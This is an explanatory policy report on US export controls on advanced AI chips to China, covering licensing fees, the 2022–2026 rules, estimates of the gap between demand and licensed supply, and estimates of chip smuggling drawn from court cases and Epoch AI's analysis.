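# Licensing revenue and diversion in export controls on advanced chips

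## How chip export licences and fees work

Export controls on advanced chips limit who abroad may buy the processors that train and run artificial intelligence. For any given chip and country, a government can ban sales, allow them freely, or license some of them and charge a fee. In 2025 the United States did all three with the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia sold it freely until April, when the government blocked sales. By August, Nvidia had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the proceeds from licensed sales.

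Licensing for a fee is the hardest of these to design. The fee and the number of chips allowed both affect smuggling, since buyers who find legal chips too expensive, or cannot get them, may turn to smugglers.

### The chip and its route to a data centre

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes chips as generally smaller than a postage stamp and made up of billions of components that store, move and process data. Advanced chips are those built for AI work and powerful enough to need an export licence for some destinations. Nvidia's H200 is the usual example.

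The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, decides which chips to control by their measured performance. Its main measure is total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Because chips differ so much in computing power, a simple count can mislead. Analysts therefore often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, so that a chip with half the computing power of an Nvidia H100 counts as half.

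Governments restrict these goods because of their economic and military importance. Semiconductors are fundamental to most industrial and national security activities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), and leaders in Washington and Beijing regard them as critical to economic competitiveness and security. When BIS announced its first broad controls, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), it cited the use of high-end chips in military applications. Chips are also a practical thing to control, because developers need large numbers of them to train a leading AI model and customs officers can count and stop them, unlike ideas.

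Many companies handle a chip before it is put to use. Nvidia and AMD design chips, and a foundry, usually TSMC in Taiwan, manufactures them. Other companies package and test them. A server maker then mounts several, commonly eight, in one machine with memory, cooling and network links. Distributors and resellers sell the servers, freight forwarders carry them, and data centre operators install them, either for their own use or to rent out the computing power. The consulting firm Accenture has estimated that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 or more times before reaching the final customer, a figure cited in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS.

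The chain starts with a few large companies and ends with many, often small ones that the chip designer can't easily see. Prosecutors have found their cases among these later companies. In *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, the law firm Morrison Foerster describes a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Its members allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, moved them to warehouses in the United States, replaced the manufacturer's logo with an invented brand and declared them as "adapters". In another case, two people allegedly sent chips through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia, using a California company founded 20 days after BIS began to require licences for those chips. Investigators caught these schemes, so they may not be typical of the ones that succeed.

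### What a licence permits and what counts as a fee

BIS controls exports of dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Exporters check their product against a BIS list, but whether they need a licence also depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. BIS also keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that face a licence requirement because of their activities. Under the foreign direct product rule, as CSIS explains, US controls also cover some goods made abroad using US technology or software, or equipment derived from it. The US can therefore regulate a chip that a Taiwanese foundry makes and a Malaysian reseller sells.

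An export licence is government permission to send a stated number of controlled goods to a stated buyer. The exporter applies, and BIS and other agencies decide. Their decision depends heavily on the policy under which they review the application. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

Licensed supply is the number of chips that companies may lawfully sell to restricted buyers. It can be measured as chips approved or chips shipped, and the two figures can differ greatly because a licence permits a sale but does not require one. The demand gap is the number of chips that restricted buyers would purchase at the ordinary world price, minus licensed supply.

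A licensing fee is any payment to the government that is in effect a condition of a licensed sale, whatever its legal form. The United States has used a share of revenue and then an import tariff. The form matters because of a legal argument over licence fees, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) has set out for Congress. Because of the tariff, an H200 made in Taiwan and bound for China first enters the United States, where the tariff is due and an independent laboratory tests a sample of the batch, before going on to China.

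Diversion occurs when chips reach a place, user or use that the rules forbid, even if the first sale was lawful. Smuggling is the narrower case in which someone physically moves chips to a restricted destination without the required licence. If a Chinese company receives 1,000 chips under a licence and passes 200 of them to a forbidden military user, those 200 chips have been diverted but not smuggled.

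Remote access, the renting of computing power on chips in another country, is harder to classify. A Chinese developer can train a model on servers in Malaysia while the chips stay where the seller sent them. Whether this counts as diversion depends on the rules in force. When BIS restricted such rentals in November 2026, it also made assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

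### Three aims that pull apart

Officials give several reasons for controlling and licensing chips, often together. Three of them should be considered separately: raising revenue, reducing diversion, and limiting the total computing power the restricted country obtains.

The revenue aim is explicit in the American case. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes President Trump as saying that licensing H200 sales would "benefit American taxpayers", along with jobs and manufacturing. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers that Trump opened at a rate of 50 percent, Huang offered 15, and Trump settled on 25. This is only Huang's recollection. If it is right, the rate was set by bargaining over market access, and that bargaining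 is no evidence of whether the rate is low enough to keep buyers away from smugglers.

The November 2026 rule on remote access serves the second aim. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the agency said the rule was meant to stop anyone from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.

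*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the licensing rule that BIS published that January, states the third aim most clearly. It says the conditions on sales are meant to keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, and it caps each product's shipments to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under President Biden, put this aim more bluntly in 2023 when she said of China, "No way are we going to let them catch up."

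Officials have also cited the health of American industry as a reason. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the January rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". This is an argument for selling more chips, so it conflicts with the third aim.

An invented example shows how far the three can diverge. Suppose buyers in a restricted country want 100,000 chips a year at the world price of $30,000. Under a total ban, smugglers bring in 20,000. The government then switches to licensing 50,000 chips at a fee of $7,500 each, and smuggling falls by half.

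| Policy | Government revenue | Chips smuggled | All chips arriving | Smuggled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ban | none | 20,000 | 20,000 | 100% |
| 50,000 licensed for a fee | $375 million | 10,000 | 60,000 | 17% |
| Free sale | none | 0 | 100,000 | 0% |

The country obtains fewer chips under the ban than under either alternative, although every chip that does arrive is smuggled. An official who cared only about limiting the country's total computing power would therefore keep the ban, even though judging it by the smuggled share would suggest abandoning it.

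The displacement ratio, which links the columns, is how many fewer chips are smuggled for each additional chip licensed. Here it is 10,000 divided by 50,000, or 0.2. Each licensed chip therefore adds 0.8 of a chip to the restricted country's total, and 50,000 of them add 40,000. In general, if the government licenses *L* chips and the displacement ratio is *d*, the total rises by *L* × (1 − *d*). The total must rise whenever the government licenses more chips than smugglers were bringing in. Even if the licences had ended smuggling entirely, the total would still have risen from 20,000 to 50,000.

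Chinese firms can also get the computing power without anyone breaking a rule. After the first controls, Nvidia supplied Chinese customers with slightly weaker chips that the controls didn't cover. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on one of these, the H800, which according to CSIS was unrestricted until October 2023. The model was so much better than analysts had expected of a Chinese firm that the Nasdaq fell 3.1 percent in a day.

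### Why a fee and a limit act differently on smuggling

In the example, 10,000 chips still come in illegally after licensing begins. Buyers want twice as many chips as the 50,000 that are licensed, so some will pay well above the world price. Suppose a chip now sells for $42,000 inside the country. The $12,000 difference from the world price is the price premium.

The premium on a smuggled chip covers the smuggler's costs and profit, while the premium on a licensed chip is a scarcity rent, a gain that exists only because the government has limited the number of chips. The government takes $7,500 of this rent as its fee. The other $4,500 goes to the seller if it raises its price, and to the buyer otherwise.

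Suppose that the cheapest smuggling route adds $9,000 to the cost of a chip, for middlemen, detours and the risk of seizure. A licensed buyer pays $37,500, including the fee, while a smuggled chip costs $39,000, so the buyer stays within the law. If the government raised the fee to $10,000, smuggling would save the buyer $1,000. The evasion-proof fee, the highest at which smuggling still costs more than buying lawfully, is therefore just under $9,000.

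That threshold matters only to a buyer who can get a licence. A buyer without one has no lawful price to compare with the smuggler's, and will pay the smuggler as long as the chip is worth the money. So a government can set a fee low enough that licensed buyers have no reason to evade it and still see a good deal of smuggling, because it licensed too few chips to meet demand. Cutting the fee would do little to reduce this smuggling, while licensing more chips would reduce it but work against the third aim.

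### The United States rules from 2022 to 2026

The American regime took shape over four years, under two administrations.

- **October 2022.** BIS restricted China's ability both to buy and to manufacture certain high-end chips.
- **October 2023.** BIS extended the controls to a much larger set of chips, having concluded that the slightly weaker ones still on sale gave China "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models.
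- **January 2025.** In the last days of the Biden administration BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered system of chip licensing for the whole world, which the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce.
- **April 2025.** The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 to China, a decision that it reversed three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
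- **August 2025.** Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales to China.
- **December 2025.** Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, and AMD its MI325X, in exchange for what the legal news service JD Supra describes as a 25 percent fee.
- **January 2026.** BIS moved applications to sell these chips to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, and Trump imposed a 25 percent tariff on the same chips as they enter the United States on their way to such buyers.
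- **November 2026.** BIS began to require a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

By then it was clear that fewer chips had been shipped than approved. Cameron reports that files released by a House of Representatives committee on 19 November 2026 showed the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese firms. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October were $2.4 billion, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). That is about $4,100 per approved chip, a small fraction of the price of an H200, so that quarter's deliveries could have covered only a small part of the approvals.

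A 25 percent share of $2.4 billion is $600 million. Unshipped chips bring in no revenue, and in the same week Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped sending licensed chips to China. She did not say why, or whether the halt would be permanent.

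## Measuring the gap between demand and licensed supply

Nobody can observe the demand gap directly while controls are in force, because buyers purchase what they can get, which may be far less than they want. Analysts have to infer it from licence applications, sales figures, prices, and estimates of the computing power a country already has.

### Building the estimate

The invented example used earlier began with buyers who wanted 100,000 chips a year at $30,000 each. Suppose that figure came from a wider one. Over the year, these buyers want computing power equal to 160,000 of the chips, and domestic manufacturers will supply enough of their own chips to do the work of 60,000. That leaves demand for 100,000 foreign chips. The government licenses 50,000 and all of them arrive, so the gap is 50,000. In symbols,

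gap = *N* − *S* − *L*

where *N* is the total need at world prices, *S* is what domestic substitutes supply, and *L* is the number of licensed chips that arrive. If sellers had delivered only 30,000 chips, the gap would have been 70,000, although the government had issued exactly the same licences.

An analyst should subtract *S* only when the estimate starts from total need. If it starts from orders for foreign chips, the buyers have already allowed for the domestic chips they expect to use.

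The size of the gap also depends on the unit used to measure it. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 estimate from the newsletter ChinaTalk, converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. On that measure, the 1.5 million H20s that China bought lawfully count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents. But the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it is arguably better than the H100 at inference, which means running a trained model for users. A gap measured in H100-equivalents is therefore most reliable for buyers who mainly train models.

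### What the licence records contain

The best evidence on American licensing is the House files that revealed the H200 approvals. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000. The table shows the exact totals from J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), along with information on deliveries from later reports.

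| Stage | Chips | Period or date |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | 3,444,160 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved | 879,868 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s among those approved | nearly 580,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | early November 2026 |
| Sold by Nvidia under licence | perhaps 60,000 to 80,000 | quarter to 25 October 2026 |

The last row is Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China divided by an assumed price of $30,000 to $40,000 a chip.

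BIS approved about one chip in four. The approvals suggest that the agency was applying a ceiling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists 75,000 Nvidia chips each for the internet companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. It also lists 75,000 AMD chips each for a ByteDance subsidiary, a Tencent subsidiary, the video platform Kuaishou and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Companies this different are unlikely to all need the same number. Two smaller approvals, 43,000 chips for the search company Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, may be closer to what those buyers wanted.

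Requests are also a poor measure of demand. Nvidia applied in December 2025 to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, J News Network reports. An H200 counts as roughly one H100-equivalent, so this application covered nearly as much computing power as all the foreign AI chips China had ever bought lawfully, which ChinaTalk puts at about 460,000 H100-equivalents.

Tencent may have wanted that many, but applicants have good reasons to ask for more than the customer currently needs. An application doesn't commit the customer to buy. A seller that expects the government to cut its request can inflate it, and a company that foresees a change of policy may seek several years' supply in one application. Two sellers can also apply to meet the same need. Nvidia and AMD both won approval to sell to ByteDance and Tencent, and if either buyer meant to choose between the suppliers, its demand appears twice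 in the requests.

Applications may also understate demand. Buyers who expected a refusal, or preferred to rent computing power abroad, may never have asked a seller to apply. Applicants also knew that a 25 percent charge was coming, and they might have wanted more chips at the ordinary world price.

The estimated gap varies about fourfold depending on which of these figures are used. If the requests represent a year's demand, subtracting the approvals leaves a gap of about 2.6 million chips, while subtracting only the chips that Nvidia seems to have sold leaves nearly 3.4 million. If half of the requests were padding, those gaps would shrink to about 840,000 and 1.6 million.

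### From approval to delivery

The BIS tables, dated 11 May 2026, list the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Data on later deliveries has to come from other sources.

In May, about 10 Chinese companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any, according to a Reuters report (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026). In July, Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that "very few" chips had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August, Nvidia told investors that its forecast for the next quarter assumed no revenue from selling data-centre processors to China, but it sold $2.4 billion worth in that quarter. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, according to Reuters.

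Those reports are reasonably consistent, since six to eight companies with 10,000 chips each would account for the $2.4 billion. Kessler's July testimony was probably accurate at the time, but it was out of date by the autumn.

By then, the main obstacle was Chinese import approval. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that China had begun to admit H200s case by case. Each company's American allowance was understood to be as high as 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong, citing two people familiar with the matter. It attributed the delay to Beijing's reluctance to depend more on American technology, despite demand from Chinese companies.

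The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It slightly exceeds the number of H200s BIS had approved by May, though later approvals could explain that. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Kessler's testimony also covered Hong Kong, so almost the entire stock would have had to arrive in under four months. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, the two sources overestimated the stock, or some of it came through other channels.

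Sellers themselves may hesitate to build chips for a market that the US or Chinese government can close. When the US government blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The licences it received that August brought in only about $60 million.

Lawful deliveries cannot exceed the smallest of three quantities: the number of chips Washington approves, the number Beijing admits and the number sellers are willing to supply. In the autumn of 2026, Beijing's limit was probably the smallest. If so, more American licences would have added few chips, raised little revenue and given buyers little reason to stop buying from smugglers.

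### Chinese chips as a substitute

Beijing's limits also protect the market of China's own chipmakers. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies had supplied chips equivalent to about 904,000 H100s in total, with a 90 percent range from 560,000 to 1.1 million. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of this, mostly through its Ascend 910C processor. Alibaba's chip unit is second, with about 70,000.

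These totals cover several years, but measuring the demand gap requires annual output. Huawei's two main chips entered production in early 2024, about two years before the estimate, so their output averaged roughly 350,000 H100-equivalents a year, although it was probably rising. Even if three-quarters of the chips that companies asked to sell to China did not reflect real demand, the remaining 860,000 would be more than double Huawei's average annual output. Domestic production on this scale reduces demand for foreign chips but does not come close to eliminating it.

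ChinaTalk converts Chinese chips to H100-equivalents using their advertised speeds, but warns that the chips may not reach those speeds in use. The uncertainty is large, since the range it gives for domestic chips is 540,000 wide, nearly the number of H200s that BIS approved.

More recent evidence also suggests that China remains short of computing power. Epoch AI, which publishes *AI chips*, estimated in November 2026 that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had just 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch also finds that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022, including Chinese-made chips, ended up in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States. ChinaTalk's figures for chips inside China come to 9 percent of the world total, but ChinaTalk drew much of its data from Epoch, so the two estimates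 are not fully independent.

James goes further on substitutes, arguing that domestic chips are cornering the Chinese market and that the H200 has come too late. This may be right about sales but not about demand, since a company that buys Huawei chips because Beijing won't let it import H200s still wants H200s. An analyst should count those domestic chips as substitutes when predicting licensed sales, but when predicting smuggling it is safer to ask how many of the buyers would switch back if they could.

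### How much the Chinese market is worth

Sellers often describe the market in dollars. In November 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated it at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 1.7 million chips a year.

Two rough calculations put Chinese demand at about $100 billion for late 2026. The chips requested in the licence applications would cost $103 billion at $30,000 each. The second calculation assumes that Chinese demand grew as fast as Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which Nvidia says rose 110 percent in a year to $107.6 billion a quarter. At that rate, Huang's $50 billion estimate would have grown to $105 billion.

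That would be nearly a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the latest rate, a large share for a country with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power. The figure could still be right, since the controls themselves have held down China's share of that power. But the estimate based on requests includes all of their padding, and the estimate based on growth assumes that Huang's starting figure was right. He had a reason to give a large number, because he was arguing for access to the market.

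Actual sales offer little support. At the rate of the $2.4 billion quarter, annual sales would be less than $10 billion. A year earlier, Nvidia's quarterly H20 sales were about $50 million. VectorShift's summary attributes the missing orders to geopolitics and growing competition within China.

$100 billion is best treated as an upper estimate of what Chinese companies might spend if they could buy any chip, including the newest, and Beijing let them. It is too large a starting point for measuring the gap between demand and licensed supply of H200s. Huang's own estimate was for a market open to more competitive products than the H20, and American rules still bar direct sales of Blackwell, the generation after the H200's.

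### The price premium as a second measure

Prices provide a check that doesn't depend on statements in license applications. If buyers in the restricted country pay well above the world price, they want more chips than they are getting. Converting that premium into a number of chips requires knowing how sharply purchases fall as the price rises.

Let *Q* be the chips that arrive by every route, *p* the premium as a fraction of the world price, and *e* the percentage by which purchases fall for each 1 percent rise in price. Assuming a straight-line relationship, demand at the world price is

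*Q* ÷ (1 − *e* × *p*)

In the invented example, a total of 60,000 chips arrive, and the premium is $12,000 on a world price of $30,000, or 0.4 of that price. If *e* is 1, demand at the world price is 60,000 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or 100,000 chips. Subtracting the 50,000 licensed chips leaves a gap of 50,000, the same as before.

| Fall in purchases for each 1% rise in price | Demand at the world price | Demand gap |
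|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 75,000 | 25,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| 1.5% | 150,000 | 100,000 |

The same premium is therefore consistent with gaps that differ by a factor of four. A rising premium usually means a growing shortage, so the premium is more useful for following a market over time than for measuring the gap at any one moment.

Published prices from inside China are scarce. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment as China Has Yet to Approve* (2026) reports that a university procurement result of 21 October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each, or about $62,000 at seven yuan to the dollar. It also reports that a mainland quote for an eight-chip H200 server had roughly tripled in a year by late October. That quote was an asking price, and nobody has confirmed a sale.

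Calculating a premium requires a price from outside China for the same product in the same month. The university paid 56 percent more if an H200 card cost $40,000 elsewhere, and 25 percent more if it cost $50,000. Taxes could explain much of the difference. A $40,000 chip would cost $50,000 if the seller passed on the full 25 percent American tariff, and $56,500 after China's 13 percent value-added tax. That would leave only about $6,000 for scarcity and the reseller's margin. A university buying two cards also has less bargaining power than a company buying thousands.

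The tripling of the server quote may partly reflect a worldwide rise in prices. If the same server had doubled in price outside China, the ratio between the Chinese and foreign prices would have grown by only half. Beijing was also restricting imports at the time, which accounted for part of any premium, so Washington can't tell from even a correctly measured premium how much of the shortage its own licences could relieve.

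### When the whole world is short of chips

The definition of the demand gap assumes that, without government interference, buyers could get as many chips as they wanted at the world price, but in 2026 they often couldn't. Epoch reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call lists memory and foundry capacity among the constraints.

Demand elsewhere is also growing quickly. Nvidia (2026) told investors in August that it expected the five largest cloud companies' capital spending to reach nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027. Amazon's cloud business is adding 2 million Nvidia processors over about two years, more than twice as many as BIS approved for China. Nvidia has responded by ordering further ahead, increasing its supply commitments from $279 billion to $390 billion in a quarter, according to secwatch.observer's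 *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

In such a market, a chip licensed for China may be one that another customer would have bought. According to EconoTimes, BIS requires applicants to show that their exports won't reduce the capacity available to American customers. The rule doesn't protect buyers in third countries. How many customers miss out on chips depends on the product. The H200 belongs to an older generation, so making one more may not reduce output of the newest chips by one, although the two may compete for memory and foundry capacity.

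Removing the controls might not close the whole gap. In the invented example, buyers got all 100,000 chips they wanted when sales were unrestricted. If manufacturers could spare only 80,000 at $30,000 each, Chinese buyers would still be 20,000 short because of a general shortage that no change in licensing policy could fix.

Demand can also exceed licensed supply in third countries whose buyers need licences. The same calculation applies there, but some of the demand comes from Chinese data-centre tenants. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) through remote access, much of it in South-East Asia. An analyst who counts a Malaysian data centre's order as Malaysian demand and its Chinese tenant's need as Chinese demand counts the same chips twice.

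The November 2026 rule on such data centres could move this demand back to China. If it cut off a tenth of the rented computing power, Chinese companies would need to replace about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between demand and licensed supply in China would then grow by up to that amount, even if BIS refused no licences for chips bound for China.

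## Estimating how many chips are diverted

Smugglers fill part of the demand gap, but nobody can count their shipments directly because they hide their activity and few chips transmit their location. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) notes that in the best-known American cases, investigators had to reconstruct the chips' movements from shipping and payment records months or years later.

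Officials can count the chips they seize, but seizures are small. Malaysian customs stopped 72 servers worth about $13 million in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars. In October they stopped another shipment worth $12.2 million, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). At $30,000 a chip, the two seizures come to about 840 chips. Such a small total could mean that there is little smuggling or that customs officers miss nearly all of it.

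Searching public documents also finds few chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit research group, found 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in all. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

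Larger estimates have to account for undetected diversion. Researchers base them on court cases, press investigations, the market for smuggled chips inside China, and customs statistics.

The type of smuggling route affects how reliable these estimates are. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, Center for a New American Security, 2025) describes two main types. Shell companies in third countries buy small quantities from resellers and re-export them. Cloud companies that act as fronts buy much larger quantities for real data centres and re-export a portion. A few of these cloud companies could account for most of the diverted chips, so missing even one could make an estimate badly wrong.

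### The documented cases

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by the American company Super Micro Computer. In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including its co-founder Wally Liaw, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of American AI technology to China. They allegedly used a company in South-East Asia to conceal the real customers (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October. Liaw pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*).

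On 8 December, prosecutors announced a new indictment that adds Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, to the case (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Prosecutors allege that he used his companies to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, and for customers in China, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). They also say the scheme used replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had left for China. If so, even an inspector's count of the servers in a building can be wrong.

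According to C4ADS, press reports describe Megaspeed as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in South-East Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports from 2022 to 2025. Those imports contained at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or their absence may have another explanation. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, and US authorities have confirmed that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation into it, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

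The third case concerns Earthmade Computer, a small Californian business. *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) announced the arrest of its owner, Greg Lui, on 1 October 2026 on charges of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million to China. He allegedly shipped them through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. In one transaction, he allegedly ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight.

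| Case | Amount | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about $2.5 billion in servers | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges and awaits trial; new defendant added on 8 December |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; the company is not a defendant in the Super Micro case |
| Earthmade | more than $300 million in servers | Owner arrested and charged |

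### What Nvidia has said

Nvidia is better placed than most to know where its chips go, but its statements have been a poor guide to diversion. In May 2025, Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of anyone diverting AI chips. The company told the Financial Times the same in July, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. By then Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. Huang later explained that Megaspeed had seemed not to want Nvidia's inspectors to look at some of the boxes in its data centres.

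On 3 December 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang also defended his earlier denials, saying he had believed Megaspeed was not diverting chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them.

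Nvidia profits from the sales in question, so Huang's admission carries more weight than his denials did because it went against his company's interests. But he gave no estimate of how many chips smugglers had taken.

### Correcting for cases that nobody has found

The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026), which lists twelve alleged cases of diversion from 2024 and 2025 and leaves out attempts known to have failed. Together, the cases involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch rounds the latter figure to "nearly 300,000" and describes it as documented, although courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

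The Super Micro case, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed's missing chips, at about 111,000, make up 89 percent of Epoch's total. Epoch treated the two as separate because Megaspeed did not appear to be the intermediary in the Super Micro case, but the December indictment makes some overlap more plausible. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were also part of the Super Micro case, the documented total would fall to about 171,000.

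To get from documented cases to an estimate of all smuggling, Epoch makes two corrections. It reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. Then it increases the total to allow for smuggling that nobody has detected. In simplified form,

chips smuggled = *D* × *a* ÷ *r*

where *D* is the number of chips in documented cases, *a* is the share of those that really reached the restricted country, and *r* is the share of all smuggling that comes to light.

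In the earlier invented example, smugglers brought in 20,000 chips a year under a total ban. An analyst could get that figure from 6,250 documented chips by assuming that 80 percent of them arrived and that investigators find a quarter of all smuggling.

The same calculation roughly reproduces Epoch's result. Epoch assumes that 50 to 100 percent of the Super Micro servers and 0 to 100 percent of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Taking the middle of each range reduces the documented total to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch also discounts the whole total for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80 percent, which leaves about 153,000. The table shows this figure divided by three possible detection rates.

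| Share of smuggling detected | Invented example | Epoch's cases, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 20,000 | 612,000 |
| 80% | 6,250 | 191,000 |

Epoch's full model draws each uncertain number at random many times and records the spread of results. Based on the diversion evidence, the median is about 530,000 and the 90 percent range is 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the result of the simple calculation.

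The detection rate therefore affects the estimate more than any other input, and it is also the least certain. Epoch's median is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. Epoch bases the rate partly on research that found that about 25 percent of tax evasion and 33 percent of corporate fraud are detected. It argues that chip smuggling should be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments.

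A single detection rate for all cases may still be misleading. A rate of 25 percent implies that, for the Super Micro case, smugglers moved another three times as much undetected. That is more plausible for many small shipments than for three more schemes of the same size. If investigators are more likely to find large schemes than small ones, Epoch's method overstates the total.

Cases can take years to surface. Earthmade's alleged shipments were over by the end of 2024, but the case was still not on Epoch's list in April 2026. The ten smaller cases on that list add up to about 30,000 H100-equivalents, and Earthmade alone could raise that total by as much as a quarter. The increase would be smaller if many of its servers held older or consumer chips, which the indictment also covers.

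### Counting sellers inside China

Researchers can also look for evidence of smuggling in sales to users. Part of this trade is visible because selling export-controlled chips is legal within China and dealers need to attract customers. Epoch cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and a New York Times report a month later that found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

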